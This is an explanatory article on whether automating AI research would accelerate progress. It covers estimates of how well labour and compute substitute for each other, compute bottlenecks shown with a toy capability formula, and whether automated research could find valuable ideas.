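Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how strongly OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards compute between 2014 and 2024, as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They found that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute are good substitutes.

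They then changed one assumption, making research depend on how many nearly full-size experiments a laboratory can run rather than on its total compute. The largest models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though compute became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, this result means that adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

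The second version seems closer to how laboratories search for methods that will work at the frontier, but the data behind it are poor. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, so the data can't show how laboratories responded to changes in that number. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

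A later estimate casts more doubt on the assumption. According to Epoch AI figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. The wrong ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. The amount of compute spent on experiments also suggests that OpenAI considered them essential, at least while people were doing the research.

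More recent work has not settled the dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* deliberately leaves out experimental compute and covers only when AI labour can replace human labour. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the existing estimates inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, possibly with AI agents as the labour. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

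Compute could also limit progress after researchers have found a better method. If the best new methods work only at large scale, as the transformer's history suggests, a laboratory needs more training compute to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. If the laboratory then doubles T to 20, capability rises to 400, because the laboratory can use more of the algorithmic improvements it has already discovered. They add that researchers may have found so many methods that depend on more compute because compute was growing while they searched. If it stopped growing, they might look for methods that work better at a fixed scale.

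The bottleneck might also ease as revenue from AI pays for more chips, though that feedback is slower than the one through software.

### Would automated research find the right ideas?

Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to speed up first in areas where a computer can check the work, such as programming and mathematics. AI might then become extremely good at making training more efficient without learning to do most other jobs. This would satisfy Brin's definition of AGI before Hassabis's.

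Some important ideas are easy to check, though. At AGI House, Brin recalled that telling a model to think step by step had seemed like "the dumbest thing ever", yet it greatly improved the model's ability. An automated system could have tested the idea in an afternoon by changing the prompt and running a benchmark. It could also test a new kind of memory by measuring whether a model retains facts from earlier documents and its old skills.

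Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover how models could learn efficiently from a few examples and update their own parameters after release. That would be a large part of what Hassabis means by continual learning, and it would help with tasks that no scorer covers.

It is harder to see how such a search would produce good judgement about what to investigate. Laboratories could train a model on the decisions of successful researchers, or reward it when its proposals turn out well. But the value of a new research direction may take years to become clear, and running more copies of the model wouldn't speed that up.
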